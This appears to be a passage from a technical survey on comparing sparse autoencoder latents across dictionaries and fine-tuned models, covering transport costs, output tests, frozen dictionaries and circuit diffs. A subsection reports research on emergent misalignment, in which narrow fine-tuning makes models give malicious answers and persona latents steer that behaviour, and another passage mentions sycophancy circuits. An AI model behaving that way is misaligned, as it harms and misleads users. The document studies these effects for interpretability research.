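$$a_j=\frac{\mathbb E[h_j^2]}{\sum_\ell \mathbb E[h_\ell^2]}.$$

The latents of the other dictionary get weights $b_k$ in the same way. Moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs $c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk})$ per unit, which is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that never fire together. The plan $P$ minimises

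$$\sum_{j,k}c_{jk}P_{jk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b),$$

where $P_{jk}$ is the weight moved from $j$ to $k$. Each latent must send out exactly its own weight $a_j$, and each latent on the other side must receive exactly $b_k$. The second term, scaled by $\varepsilon$, penalises plans that differ from spreading every latent's weight over the whole other dictionary in proportion to $b$. It makes the plan unique and easier to compute, at the price of some blurring.

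If the dictionaries are equally wide, all weights are equal and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the best plan is the one-to-one matching. With energy weights, a latent that splits into four equal parts sends 25% of its weight to each part, at a cost of 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 per unit of weight, half the maximum. A harmless split therefore shows up as substantial disagreement in the total cost.

For a pair of latents, $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of the first latent's weight that goes to the second, and $P_{jk}/b_k$ is the share of the second's weight that comes from the first. These shares can differ widely. For the two latents for words like "mom" and "dad" mentioned earlier, the shared weight is 98.75% of latent 21's weight in one dictionary and 54.76% of latent 13's in the other. Since both percentages refer to the same weight, latent 13 has about 0.9875 / 0.5476 = 1.8 times the weight of latent 21.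 Latent 13 is also less specialised, with 54% of its energy on a list of family words, compared with 81% for latent 21.

### The same dictionaries on two topics

That pair comes from an experiment on how the choice of texts affects a comparison. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five TopK SAEs from different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a model trained on children's stories. Each SAE had 64 latents, with 16 active per token. They compared all ten pairs of SAEs on 768 stories about animals and again on 768 about family, without changing the model or the SAEs.

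| Score, averaged over ten pairs of SAEs | Animals | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to some latent | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Latents with an uncentred similarity of at least 0.7 to some latent | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Average uncentred similarity, one-to-one | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Transport cost with energy weights ($\varepsilon = 0.3$) | 1.028 | 1.054 |

Almost a third of the latents recur when matched by activity, compared with almost none when matched by direction. Part of that gap probably comes from the uncentred score, which is high by chance when latents fire this often.

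The directions are the same on every topic, so a score that compares only directions can't change. The transport cost was 2.6% higher on family stories than on the other topic, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and it was higher for all ten pairs. About 64% of the difference came from changes in how much energy each latent carried, and the rest came from changes in which latents fired together. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same average on both topics because it gives equal weight to latents that hardly fire and latents that fire constantly.

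The difference between topics did not appear clearly in larger models. On GPT-2, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with ten seeds each, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. But individual latents can change even when the total stays similar. In these models, Suvorikova and colleagues tested 120 transported shares in each setting, and between 55 and 73 differed significantly between the topics. Anyone reporting that 80% of one latent corresponds to another therefore needs to say which texts they used.

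The blurring from $\varepsilon$ is a more serious problem in practice. When a dictionary is compared with itself, all of each latent's weight should stay on that latent. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, almost all of the weight did so in TinyStories-1M, but only 77% to 81% did in GPT-2 and less than 30% in Pythia-160M. A small share between two Pythia latents may therefore reflect the method more than the latents, so each share should appear next to the share the latent gets when matched with itself.

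### Similar contexts instead of identical tokens

The scores so far give credit only when two latents fire on the same token. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, relax this. They take the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly and look up the model's hidden state (its activation vector) at each. The latent becomes a cloud of points $z_p$ with weights $w_p$ proportional to its activation. The distance between two latents is the lowest cost of moving one cloud onto the other:

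$$D(i,j)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c(z_p,z_q),$$

where $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from point $p$ to point $q$ and $c$ is the distance between the points. Suvorikova and colleagues move weight between the latents of two dictionaries, while here the weight moves between the contexts of two latents. Two latents that fire on different sentences about accountants can end up close together even if they share no tokens.

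Cao and colleagues used this to match latents between layers of one model, with the target layer's hidden states as the common space for both clouds. A language model described both latents in each pair and judged whether the descriptions were similar. From layer 12 to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, it judged 58.6% of their matches to be similar, compared with 20.4% of the matches made by decoder cosine. From layer 12 to layer 25, the figures were 33.6% and 10.0%. The two methods did about equally well between neighbouring layers of GPT-2.

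They also replaced the latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss. On Gemma, the loss differed between the methods only in the fourth decimal place, so most of the evidence for an advantage there comes from the descriptions.

The method could extend to two models by running both on the same texts and using the base model's hidden states for both clouds. This is untested, and it would miss distinctions that the copy learned in fine-tuning but the base model doesn't represent, because the base model's hidden states won't separate those contexts. Latents that fire on the same tokens for different purposes also remain indistinguishable, because their clouds coincide.

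### Matching by written descriptions

Descriptions are also useful for finding candidate matches, not only for judging them. A language model reads each latent's most activating texts, writes a short explanation, and pairs latents whose explanations agree. The two models don't need to share axes, a tokeniser or texts, so this method works where the others fail. It can also find complex latents that share a theme but whose activation strengths differ too much from token to token to correlate highly.

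A shared description is weak evidence that two latents are the same feature. Lan and colleagues tried pairing latents by meaning alone, which worked well on some examples but not consistently. One reason is that many latents in a single dictionary can fit the same description. Cao and colleagues showed this with latents for adding two digits. They ran Gemma 2 2B on all 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and plotted each latent's activation at the equals sign on a ten-by-ten grid. One latent fired only when the first number was 5, and others had different patterns. "Addition of small numbers" would describe all of them, but exchanging one for another in a circuit would change which sums the circuit explains. Volunteers used these grids to rank proposed matches without knowing which method had produced each match, and they preferred the cloud method by a wide margin.

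Descriptions also tend to cover only the strongest activations and what triggers them. A latent for full stops and one that promotes capital letters could both get the label "end of sentence". In the accountant example, the latent might keep the label "accountant" after fine-tuning because that word still activates it most, even though it now also responds weakly to job descriptions. The label would then omit the change that explains the new behaviour.

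Different labels don't show that the features differ either, because language models don't describe or judge latents the same way every time. Cao and colleagues ran their evaluation five times because the ratings fluctuated. Before treating disagreement between two models' labels as a finding, a researcher should check how often the labels disagree when the same latent is described twice, and how often two different latents in one dictionary get matching labels.

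A stricter test is to give a language model the explanation written for the base model's latent, have it predict where the copy's latent will fire on new texts, and score the predictions. The researcher should then score the same explanation against the copy's other latents on related subjects. If the predictions fit several of them about equally well, the explanation describes a topic they share, and choosing between them requires other evidence.

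## Testing a match by what its two features do

Two latents can write similar directions and fire on similar inputs but still affect the model differently. A more direct check is to remove each latent in turn and compare how the model's output changes. Li, whose study of image models was the source of the strict cosine thresholds mentioned earlier, ran this test on models with fixed weights, so only the dictionaries differed.

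### The output test

The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch. At one layer, Li subtracted a latent's contribution $h_i d_i$ from every vector, ran the later layers on what remained, and recorded the change in the output, $\delta_i$. Li then did the same with the latent's match in an SAE trained from another seed, using one-to-one matching on decoder cosines. If $\delta'_i$ is the change from removing the match, the output error is

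$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta'_i-\delta_i\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images that the SAEs had not trained on. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

A match whose removal does nothing scores 1. A match whose removal changes the output in the same way but half as strongly scores 0.25 and just passes. If the two features are swapped, the pair scores 1 and fails, because the error is now relative to the smaller change. The error is therefore worth computing in both directions.

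Li used three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. For each, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired every one with its match in the other four. That gives 2,560 pairs per combination.

| | DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
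| Share that would pass at a limit of 0.1 | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Share that would pass at a limit of 0.5 | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Latents that pass with all four other SAEs, out of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. That layer also had the least sparse SAEs, with about 552 latents active per token compared with 76 in the last column, so its low pass rate may be due as much to the dictionaries as to the layer.

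Splitting explains few of the failures. Li replaced the single match with up to eight latents from the other SAE, and then with a weighted sum of all that SAE's latents. The weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the last column.

### What the controls show

These pass rates would mean little if unrelated latents also passed. In the two controls described earlier, none of 3,200 pairs from SAEs with frozen random decoder directions passed in any setting, and one of 5,120 pairs from SAEs trained on random vectors passed. Li did not run the second control for layer 6. When Li kept the ordinary SAEs but reassigned the matches at random, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

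Li also made a copy of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoders among the latents. Each latent and its match then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, although they usually fired on different patches. None of these 640 pairs passed in any setting, but all 640 pairs passed when the copy only reordered and rescaled the latents. A decoder cosine of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same thing.

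Similar mismatches can arise in ordinary training. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with 22 known, well-represented features. In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 features had a latent whose cosine with the feature's direction was at least 0.90 but which never fired when the feature was present, compared with two in a good SAE. Because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine and the network stored some features in opposite directions, a latent for one feature could count as a match for its opposite. Removing such a latent did not affect the feature, but steering along the latent's direction did.

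Li chose the limit of 0.25, the checks on altered copies and the two controls with specially trained SAEs before scoring the three main settings. Li added the randomly reassigned matches, the alternative limits and the test described next, which needs less compute, after seeing the results. Li also planned to check whether latents that pass keep their meaning in the other SAE, but more than nine in ten of the sampled latents did not clearly correspond to any labelled object in the images.

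### A cheaper test at the layer

The output test is slow because the later layers have to run again for every latent. Li's layer test skips them and compares the vectors that the two latents add. Let $c$ be their decoder cosine, $\rho$ their uncentred activation similarity, and $r$ the overall size of the match's activations divided by that of the first latent's. Because each direction has length one, the error at the layer is

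$$\frac{\sum\lVert h'd'-hd\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert hd\rVert^2} = \frac{\sum h'^2+\sum h^2-2c\sum hh'}{\sum h^2} = 1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Suppose the two latents are equally strong, so $r = 1$. With $c = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the error is 2 − 1.44 = 0.56, and the pair fails even though both similarities are above 0.7. With $c = 0.96$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the error is about 0.18, and the pair passes. The error also depends on relative strength. If a match writes the same direction on the same tokens but twice as strongly, both similarities are 1, but the error is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1.

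For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. To pass, a pair therefore needs $c\rho$ to be at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, however closely the activations agree. A study that counts latents as recurring at a cosine threshold of 0.7 will include many that fail this test.

The layer test mispredicted the output test's result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li's rule based on decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. The layer test also made fewer errors than Li's rule on new images and on a second sample of latents. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer test took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test.

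The later layers can still amplify a small difference. Li picked out eight pairs on which the layer test and the output test seemed to disagree. On images that no earlier step had used, only one of these disagreements clearly held up, with an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output. The layer test is therefore a good way to screen thousands of pairs, but a claim that rests on a single match still needs the output test.

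### What a failed pair can mean

Li's single-author study uses small SAEs for image models, and each comparison involves a single unchanged model. It also compares latents one at a time, which is a problem when two dictionaries divide the same region differently. In the earlier example, based on the explanation of Gerasimov and colleagues, two dictionaries each cover a plane with three latents, and the nearest latents have a cosine of 0.5. The layer error is therefore at least 0.75 and every pair fails, even though removing all three latents from either dictionary removes the same vectors.

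A failed pair may therefore belong to two groups of latents that have the same combined effect. Li's replacements don't test for this, because they compare one latent with several, not one group with another. For a circuit, the researcher could remove each whole group of related latents and compute the same error for the groups.

### Measuring effects in a language model

No one seems to have published a version of Li's test for language-model dictionaries trained from different seeds. The closest work is Noël's *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026). Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and six on Gemma 3 1B. Each model's SAEs started from the same weights but differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the text. Noël removed a latent at one token and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

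Researchers usually take this measurement at the token where the latent fires most strongly, but that token depends on the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, only 13.9% of latents fired most strongly on the same token in two SAEs. When each of six SAEs was measured at its own tokens, 7.6% of the variance in the measured effects came from individual latents having different effects in different SAEs. When all six were measured at the same tokens, this share was indistinguishable from zero. On Gemma 3 1B, using the same tokens reduced the share from 11.9% to 2.4%. Much of the apparent functional difference between two SAEs may therefore come from measuring them at different tokens.

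The result is probably too optimistic for dictionaries with different seeds, as Noël points out. It also covers only 93 latents in one model and 53 in the other, because the latents had to fire at the same tokens in all six SAEs. Noël's measure captures the size of a change but not its content. If removing one latent made "an" less likely and removing another made "Paris" less likely, the two could get the same score, but Li's error would distinguish them.

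The two features' effects also have to be measured on the same prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed latents of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded the changes in the logits, the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities. Few latents changed the logits in a consistent direction. Latents involved in copying had especially inconsistent effects, since the word to be copied differs from prompt to prompt. Two identical copying latents could therefore look unrelated if a researcher averaged their effects over different prompts.

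Hoang and colleagues used the SAE's reconstruction as the baseline for each latent's effect, so that reconstruction error would not count as part of the effect. This works well for one dictionary, but two dictionaries have different reconstructions, so the two latents being compared would have different baselines. Li's method subtracts each latent's contribution from the original activation, which gives both latents the same baseline.

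A pair can fail because its latents fire at different times or because they write different things. To test only what they write, a researcher can add each latent's decoder direction at the same token and strength, whether or not the latent would fire there. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) does this with two latents from one Pythia-160M SAE that have a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. It compares each with a control latent that fires about as often but writes a nearly perpendicular direction.

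### When the rest of the model has changed too

To compare the effects of features in two models, the researcher must measure them in a space that both models share. Logits work if the models have the same vocabulary, but final activations aren't directly comparable if the models use different axes. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researcher should subtract the average logit change over the vocabulary from each logit's change before comparing the effects.

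A harder problem is that fine-tuning may have changed the later layers. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the vectors that the base model's latent and the copy's latent add, and let $G_0$ and $G_1$ approximate how each model's later layers turn a small change into logits. The difference between the two effects is then

$$G_1v_1-G_0v_0 = G_0(v_1-v_0)+(G_1-G_0)v_1.$$

The first term comes from the latents and the second from the later layers. Two identical latents can therefore fail the output test because the later layers changed.

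If the models share their axes, the researcher can separate the terms by removing each latent's contribution from both models. Suppose this lowers the logit of "an" relative to "a" by these invented amounts:

| Contribution removed | In the base model | In the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's "accountant" latent | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Copy's "accountant" latent | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Within a given model, the two latents have nearly the same effect, so the change is in how the later layers respond. Comparing each latent only in its own model gives 0.2 and 1.6, which looks like a large change in the latent itself. The latent would have changed if the top row had been 0.2 and 0.2 and the bottom row 1.5 and 1.6. The full comparison would use the whole vector of logits and many prompts, and it becomes less reliable if fine-tuning has moved the activations far apart.

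An overall change in scale can also make pairs fail the test. If every effect in the copy is twice as large, each pair scores 1 even when the pattern of changes is identical. Reporting the cosine between the two effects separately from the ratio of their sizes shows when only the scale has changed.

This test also needs a same-model baseline, because in Li's settings between 30% and 88% of matched pairs failed although the model had not changed. A failure between a base model and its copy is informative only for a latent that reliably passes when the base model's dictionary is retrained. If reliable means passing with all four other SAEs, between 8% and 58% of the latents Li sampled qualified.

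### Matching by position in the circuit

An attribution graph offers another kind of functional evidence. If two latents receive input from the same sources and feed the same targets, they may well be the same feature. Activity alone may not distinguish a latent for full stops from one that promotes capital letters, but the graph's edges could. The edges also don't depend on the models' axes.

A direct connection between two latents is much weaker evidence of a match, because one latent can strongly influence another without meaning the same thing. Cao and colleagues included a baseline that paired latents across layers by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much one latent influences another. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, a language model judged only 8.6% of these pairs to be similar, compared with 66.2% of pairs matched by decoder cosine. Between layers 12 and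 13 of Gemma 2 2B, attribution patching reached 27.2%, slightly better than decoder cosine.

Comparing two latents by their edges requires knowing which edges correspond. This is easy for edges from prompt tokens or to output tokens, because those tokens are the same in both graphs. Edges to other latents can be compared only after those latents have been matched, so one wrong match can lead to wrong matches for neighbouring latents.

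Matching by edges becomes circular when the claim is that the edges changed. Suppose each latent has three edges, with these invented weights:

| Latent | From the token "financial" | To a latent for money words | To the latent that promotes "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accountant" in the base model | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| "Auditor" in the base model | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Accountant" in the copy | 3 | 2 | 2 |

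The true change is that "accountant" now promotes "an". But the edges of the copy's "accountant" have a cosine of 0.97 with those of the base model's "auditor", and only 0.87 with those of the base model's "accountant". Matching by edges would pair the copy's "accountant" with the base model's "auditor" and make the wiring look almost unchanged. The base model's "accountant" might then seem to have vanished.

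Using the output test to choose partners creates the same difficulty, because the test rejects the latents whose effects have changed. The evidence for a match has to exclude whatever the claim says is different. If the claim is about a latent's outgoing edges, a researcher can match the latent by direction, activity and incoming edges, then measure the outgoing ones. As with activity, they can instead choose the match on prompts where the two models behave alike, but this works only if the latent's role is similar across prompts. The results of Hoang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is.

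Edges also vary when neither the model nor the dictionary changes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports circuits for toxic text and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on Gemma 2 2B, each built twice, from two random draws of example prompts. Of all the edges found in either draw, 77% appeared in both for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy. If two circuits have 100 edges each, a 58% overlap means about 27 edges in each are missing from the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rewording the prompts for one task can produce systematically different circuits. A comparison of two models therefore needs the same prompts for both, and a count of how many edges change when the prompts are redrawn for the base model alone.

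## Applying one fixed dictionary to both models

Researchers have to match latents only because they train a separate dictionary for each model. They can instead train one dictionary on the base model, freeze its weights and apply it to the fine-tuned model. Each latent then has the same index and the same encoder and decoder directions in both models, so researchers don't have to match it. If latent 500 fires more strongly in the fine-tuned model on the same text, the activations fed into the dictionary must have changed.

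This also simplifies the difference between two graphs. In Li's product $W = EJD$, both models now share $E$ and $D$, so

$$W_1 - W_0 = E(J_1-J_0)D.$$

Applying one fixed dictionary to both models removes the term for the difference between two dictionaries, so the measured change for an unchanged model is exactly zero. The result still depends on the dictionary's random seed, so if a latent seems to change, the comparison is worth repeating with a second frozen dictionary trained from another seed.

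A frozen dictionary can show that a latent fires on different inputs or has different edges in the two models, but not that a feature writes a new direction, because $d_j$ is fixed. It also has no latents for features that only the copy has.

The method assumes that a dictionary trained on the original model still describes the fine-tuned copy. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies public SAEs to Gemma 3 1B before and after further training on four tasks. It argues that any change in a latent's output reflects a change in the model, because the SAE is fixed. The model's activations must have changed, but the latent may be responding to a pattern that was absent from the SAE's training data, so the feature it used to track may not have changed.

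### Do dictionaries transfer to fine-tuned models?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested this on three pairs of models. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of each base model and another on its chat version. They then replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured the loss in predicting ordinary text. Two of the pairs gave opposite results:

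| Model | SAE trained on | Active latents per token | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B chat | base | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B chat | chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | base | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | below zero |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | chat | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 79.1% |

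Measured by loss, the base model's SAE did almost as well on the Mistral chat model as the chat model's own SAE. On Gemma it failed completely, which Kissane and colleagues attribute to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models.

The other columns show that the base SAE fit Mistral's chat model less well than its base model. It used about a third more latents per token on the chat model and still explained less of the variance. A researcher comparing the two models latent by latent would count the extra activity as change. Some of it may reflect what the model learned in chat training, but some may occur only because the dictionary fits less well.

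The table also leaves out tokens with unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and are mostly line breaks and start-of-text markers. Including them lowers the variance that the base SAE explains on the Mistral chat model to 32%.

Later tests mostly confirm that moving an SAE from one model to the other adds little to the loss. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B did nearly as well on the chat version as SAEs trained for it. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a base SAE raised the loss by 0.86 on Gemma 2 2B and by 0.89 on its chat version. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result, except at the deepest layer, for Dream-7B, which writes text by filling in masked tokens.

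However, average loss is weak evidence about any one feature. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds a few chat-specific ones that hardly affect next-token prediction. A frozen dictionary could miss all the new ones and still pass these tests.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports this concern. It compares the public Gemma SAEs with copies trained further on chat data. The losses were similar, but the base SAE's reconstruction of the direction that controls refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the adapted SAE. At 0.86, the reconstruction has an error component perpendicular to the original that is about half the reconstruction's length. Testing a dictionary on the behaviour under study is therefore better than relying on its average loss.

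### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad advice in one field can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on some of GPT-4o's pre-training text, then applied this frozen dictionary to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

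They measured how much each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 latents that rose most. They then added each latent's direction to the original model's activations and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment.

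The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its rise in activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies personas the model may have learned in pre-training. Their method partly builds in this conclusion, because a dictionary from before fine-tuning can describe the change only as more or less of what it already contains. Steering provides more independent evidence. Adding a direction makes the original model more misaligned, and subtracting the same direction makes the fine-tuned models less misaligned, so it seems to play a similar role in both. But steering doesn't show how much of the change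 the ten latents account for. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of bad behaviours, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixes.

Follow-up work supports the general account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning and found that latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception grew stronger. Steering aligned models with a single latent made up to 62% of their answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted its persona directions before any misaligned model existed and compared them with an equal number of random directions. This makes it harder to argue that the search only found a description that fits the misaligned model after the fact.

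Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o was a favourable case. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so they expected the representations to stay similar, and they already knew which behaviour to look for.

### Comparing circuits before and after a factual edit

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, use a frozen dictionary to compare whole attribution graphs. They change one fact in Gemma 2 2B, so they know what the comparison ought to find. Their method has five steps:

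1. Take a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and replace the answer with "Rome". They do this with MEMIT, an editing method that changes MLP weights, here in layers 3 to 10.
2. Build a graph for the same prompt in each model, using one frozen cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 latents. Measure influence on "Paris" in the original model's graph and on "Rome" in the edited one's.
3. For every latent at every token, compute the change in activation, in influence and in the weights of its outgoing edges.
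4. Discard changes that are no larger than those on control prompts, which ask about other subjects with the same original answer, such as a different place in Paris.
5. Rank the remaining nodes by how much they changed.

For the third step, they also scale each change in activation. If a node's activation is $a_0$ in the original model and $a_1$ in the edited one, the scaled change is

$$\delta = \frac{a_1-a_0}{\max(a_0,a_1)}.$$

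A node that goes from 2 to 5 has $\delta = 0.6$. A node that was silent and now fires has $\delta = 1$ and is labeled "appeared", while one that falls silent has $\delta = -1$ and is labeled "disappeared". The final ranking multiplies the size of $\delta$ by the size of the change in influence. Because $\delta$ is 1 or −1 for nearly every node, the ranking depends mostly on the size of the change in influence.

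The counts are almost useless without the control prompts. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph were new, and 27.2% of the nodes in the original model's graph had disappeared. The shared nodes therefore made up about 73% of the original graph but less than 6% of the edited one, which implies that the edited graph was many times larger. A single fact about the Eiffel Tower seems unlikely to require that many new features.

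Friedman and Song then set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of the activation changes on the control prompts. This reduced appeared nodes from 94.4% to 14.0% of the graph and disappeared nodes from 27.2% to 3.2%.

For the Eiffel Tower edit, the top-ranked nodes make sense. The latents that disappeared include one that fires on "Louvre Museum in Paris", and those that appeared include one that promotes "Caesar" and "legion". But one of the highest-ranked appeared latents also ranked near the top for 11 of the 24 other edits, most of which had nothing to do with Rome. It sits at the subject's last token in one of the layers that MEMIT changes, so it probably responds to the editing method rather than the edited fact. Fine-tuning could leave similar traces, and comparing several unrelated fine-tuned copies would help identify them.

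### How much the edit damages the dictionary

Friedman and Song used two graph scores to check whether the transcoder still fits the edited model. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that doesn't come directly from error nodes. On edited prompts, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on the control prompts.

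The same damage can cause both drops, because losses accumulate along a path. If 91% of the input at each step is free of error, a five-step path keeps 0.91⁵, or 62%. At 85% per step, it keeps only 44%.

Some of this damage is unavoidable, because the frozen transcoder still predicts the original MLP. If $T(u)$ is its prediction, the edited MLP's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}_1(u) = T(u) + \big[\mathrm{MLP}_0(u)-T(u)\big] + \big[\mathrm{MLP}_1(u)-\mathrm{MLP}_0(u)\big].$$

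The first bracket is the transcoder's original error and the second is the change made by the edit, and the error node contains both. Layer 3 is the first edited layer, so its MLP receives the same input as before and its latents have the same activations as in the original model, even though the layer's output has changed. Latents in later layers change only because the edit has altered the residual stream. The graph can therefore show which latents respond to the new fact, but the step where the model retrieves that fact appears as an error node with no incoming edges.

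The control prompts do not account for this damage. They measure how much latents change where the dictionary still fits, but it fits worse on the edited prompts, and some latents may fire for that reason alone. The 14.0% that remain could include many such latents. A stricter control would compare the edit with another change of similar size at the same layers and tokens, such as a random change that leaves the answer as "Paris".

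Friedman and Song also tried adapting the dictionary, by training a copy of it on the edited model's activations. This gives four combinations:

| | Original dictionary | Adapted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | D |
| Edited model | B | C |

Comparing A with B measures the effect of the edit. B and C differ only in the dictionary, so comparing them shows what adaptation does for the edited model. D is a control. A and D both use the original model, so any difference between them comes from adapting the dictionary.

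After a single edit, adaptation hardly improved the replacement score, and A and D were almost identical. This is only weak evidence that adaptation can't repair the damage. Training used general Wikipedia text and stopped after 100 steps, because the edit had barely affected the dictionary's performance on that kind of text. Training on sentences about the edited fact might have worked better.

When one model received 50 or more edits, training ran longer and the control became important. The cosine similarity between the activations in A and D fell to about 0.2, then recovered to about 0.75 with more edits. At that point, a difference between B and C could come from dictionary changes that have little to do with the edits, so Friedman and Song kept the original dictionary for their main results.

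### Do the changed nodes matter?

A list of the most influential latents in either graph might look as convincing as these lists. Friedman and Song tested this by patching nodes in the original model. They strengthened nodes that had appeared to see whether the new answer's logit rose, and removed or reversed nodes that had disappeared to see whether the old answer's logit fell. As a baseline, they patched the same number of the most influential nodes in the relevant graph, whether or not those nodes had changed. The table shows the change in the answer's logit, relative to the average logit, when they patched the top 5% of nodes together in 24 edits.

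| Nodes patched | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed nodes, without the cutoff | +9.98 | −42.4 |
| Most influential nodes, same number | +5.90 | −41.3 |
| Changed nodes that pass the cutoff | +8.16 | −24.8 |
| Most influential nodes, same number | +4.94 | −35.3 |

Comparing the graphs helped find nodes that promote the new answer. It did not help much with the old answer, where the most influential nodes did about as well as those found by comparison without the cutoff, and clearly better with it. Ranking nodes by their influence on the old answer requires only the original model's graph, so a researcher who wants to know what supports "Paris" could skip the edit.

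The advantage on the new answer may arise because the most influential nodes in the edited graph include many that were already active, such as those that respond to questions about a city. Strengthening these would not favour Rome over Paris. All the effects are also best-case figures, since each set of nodes was scored at its most effective strength, which could be several times its natural activation.

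Patching single nodes worked less well and rarely changed the answer much. The influence ranking also outperformed the list of changed nodes in most settings. The evidence therefore better supports a claim about a group of latents than a claim that one particular latent carries the fact.

### Where new features go

With a frozen SAE, a new feature can end up in the reconstruction error or in the existing latents. Suppose fine-tuning gives the copy a feature that writes along a unit vector $g$ with strength 3, and the SAE has no latent for it. If no existing latent reads along $g$, the whole feature goes into the reconstruction error and no latent changes.

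Now suppose an old latent reads and writes a direction $d$ that has a cosine of 0.4 with $g$. The new feature raises this latent's input by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is enough to make it fire if its threshold is 1. The squared error that remains is

$$\lVert 3g-1.2d\rVert^2 = 9+1.44-2.88 = 7.56,$$

or 84% of the feature's squared size. The old latent captures only 16% of the new feature, but its activity is the only part that a researcher can read. If the latent was for "auditor", they might report that "auditor" now fires on job descriptions, when the copy has really learned something else.

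A change of direction can also look like a change of strength. If fine-tuning rotates the "accountant" direction by 30 degrees, the frozen latent receives 87% of its usual input. The feature seems weaker, even if the fine-tuned model's later layers have adjusted to the new direction and use it as much as before.

Reconstruction errors help catch both problems. For each latent that seems to fire on new inputs, the researcher can compare the base model's error on those inputs with the copy's. If the error grew wherever the latent began to fire, the latent may be substituting for a feature the dictionary lacks. If the error stayed the same, the old interpretation is more plausible.

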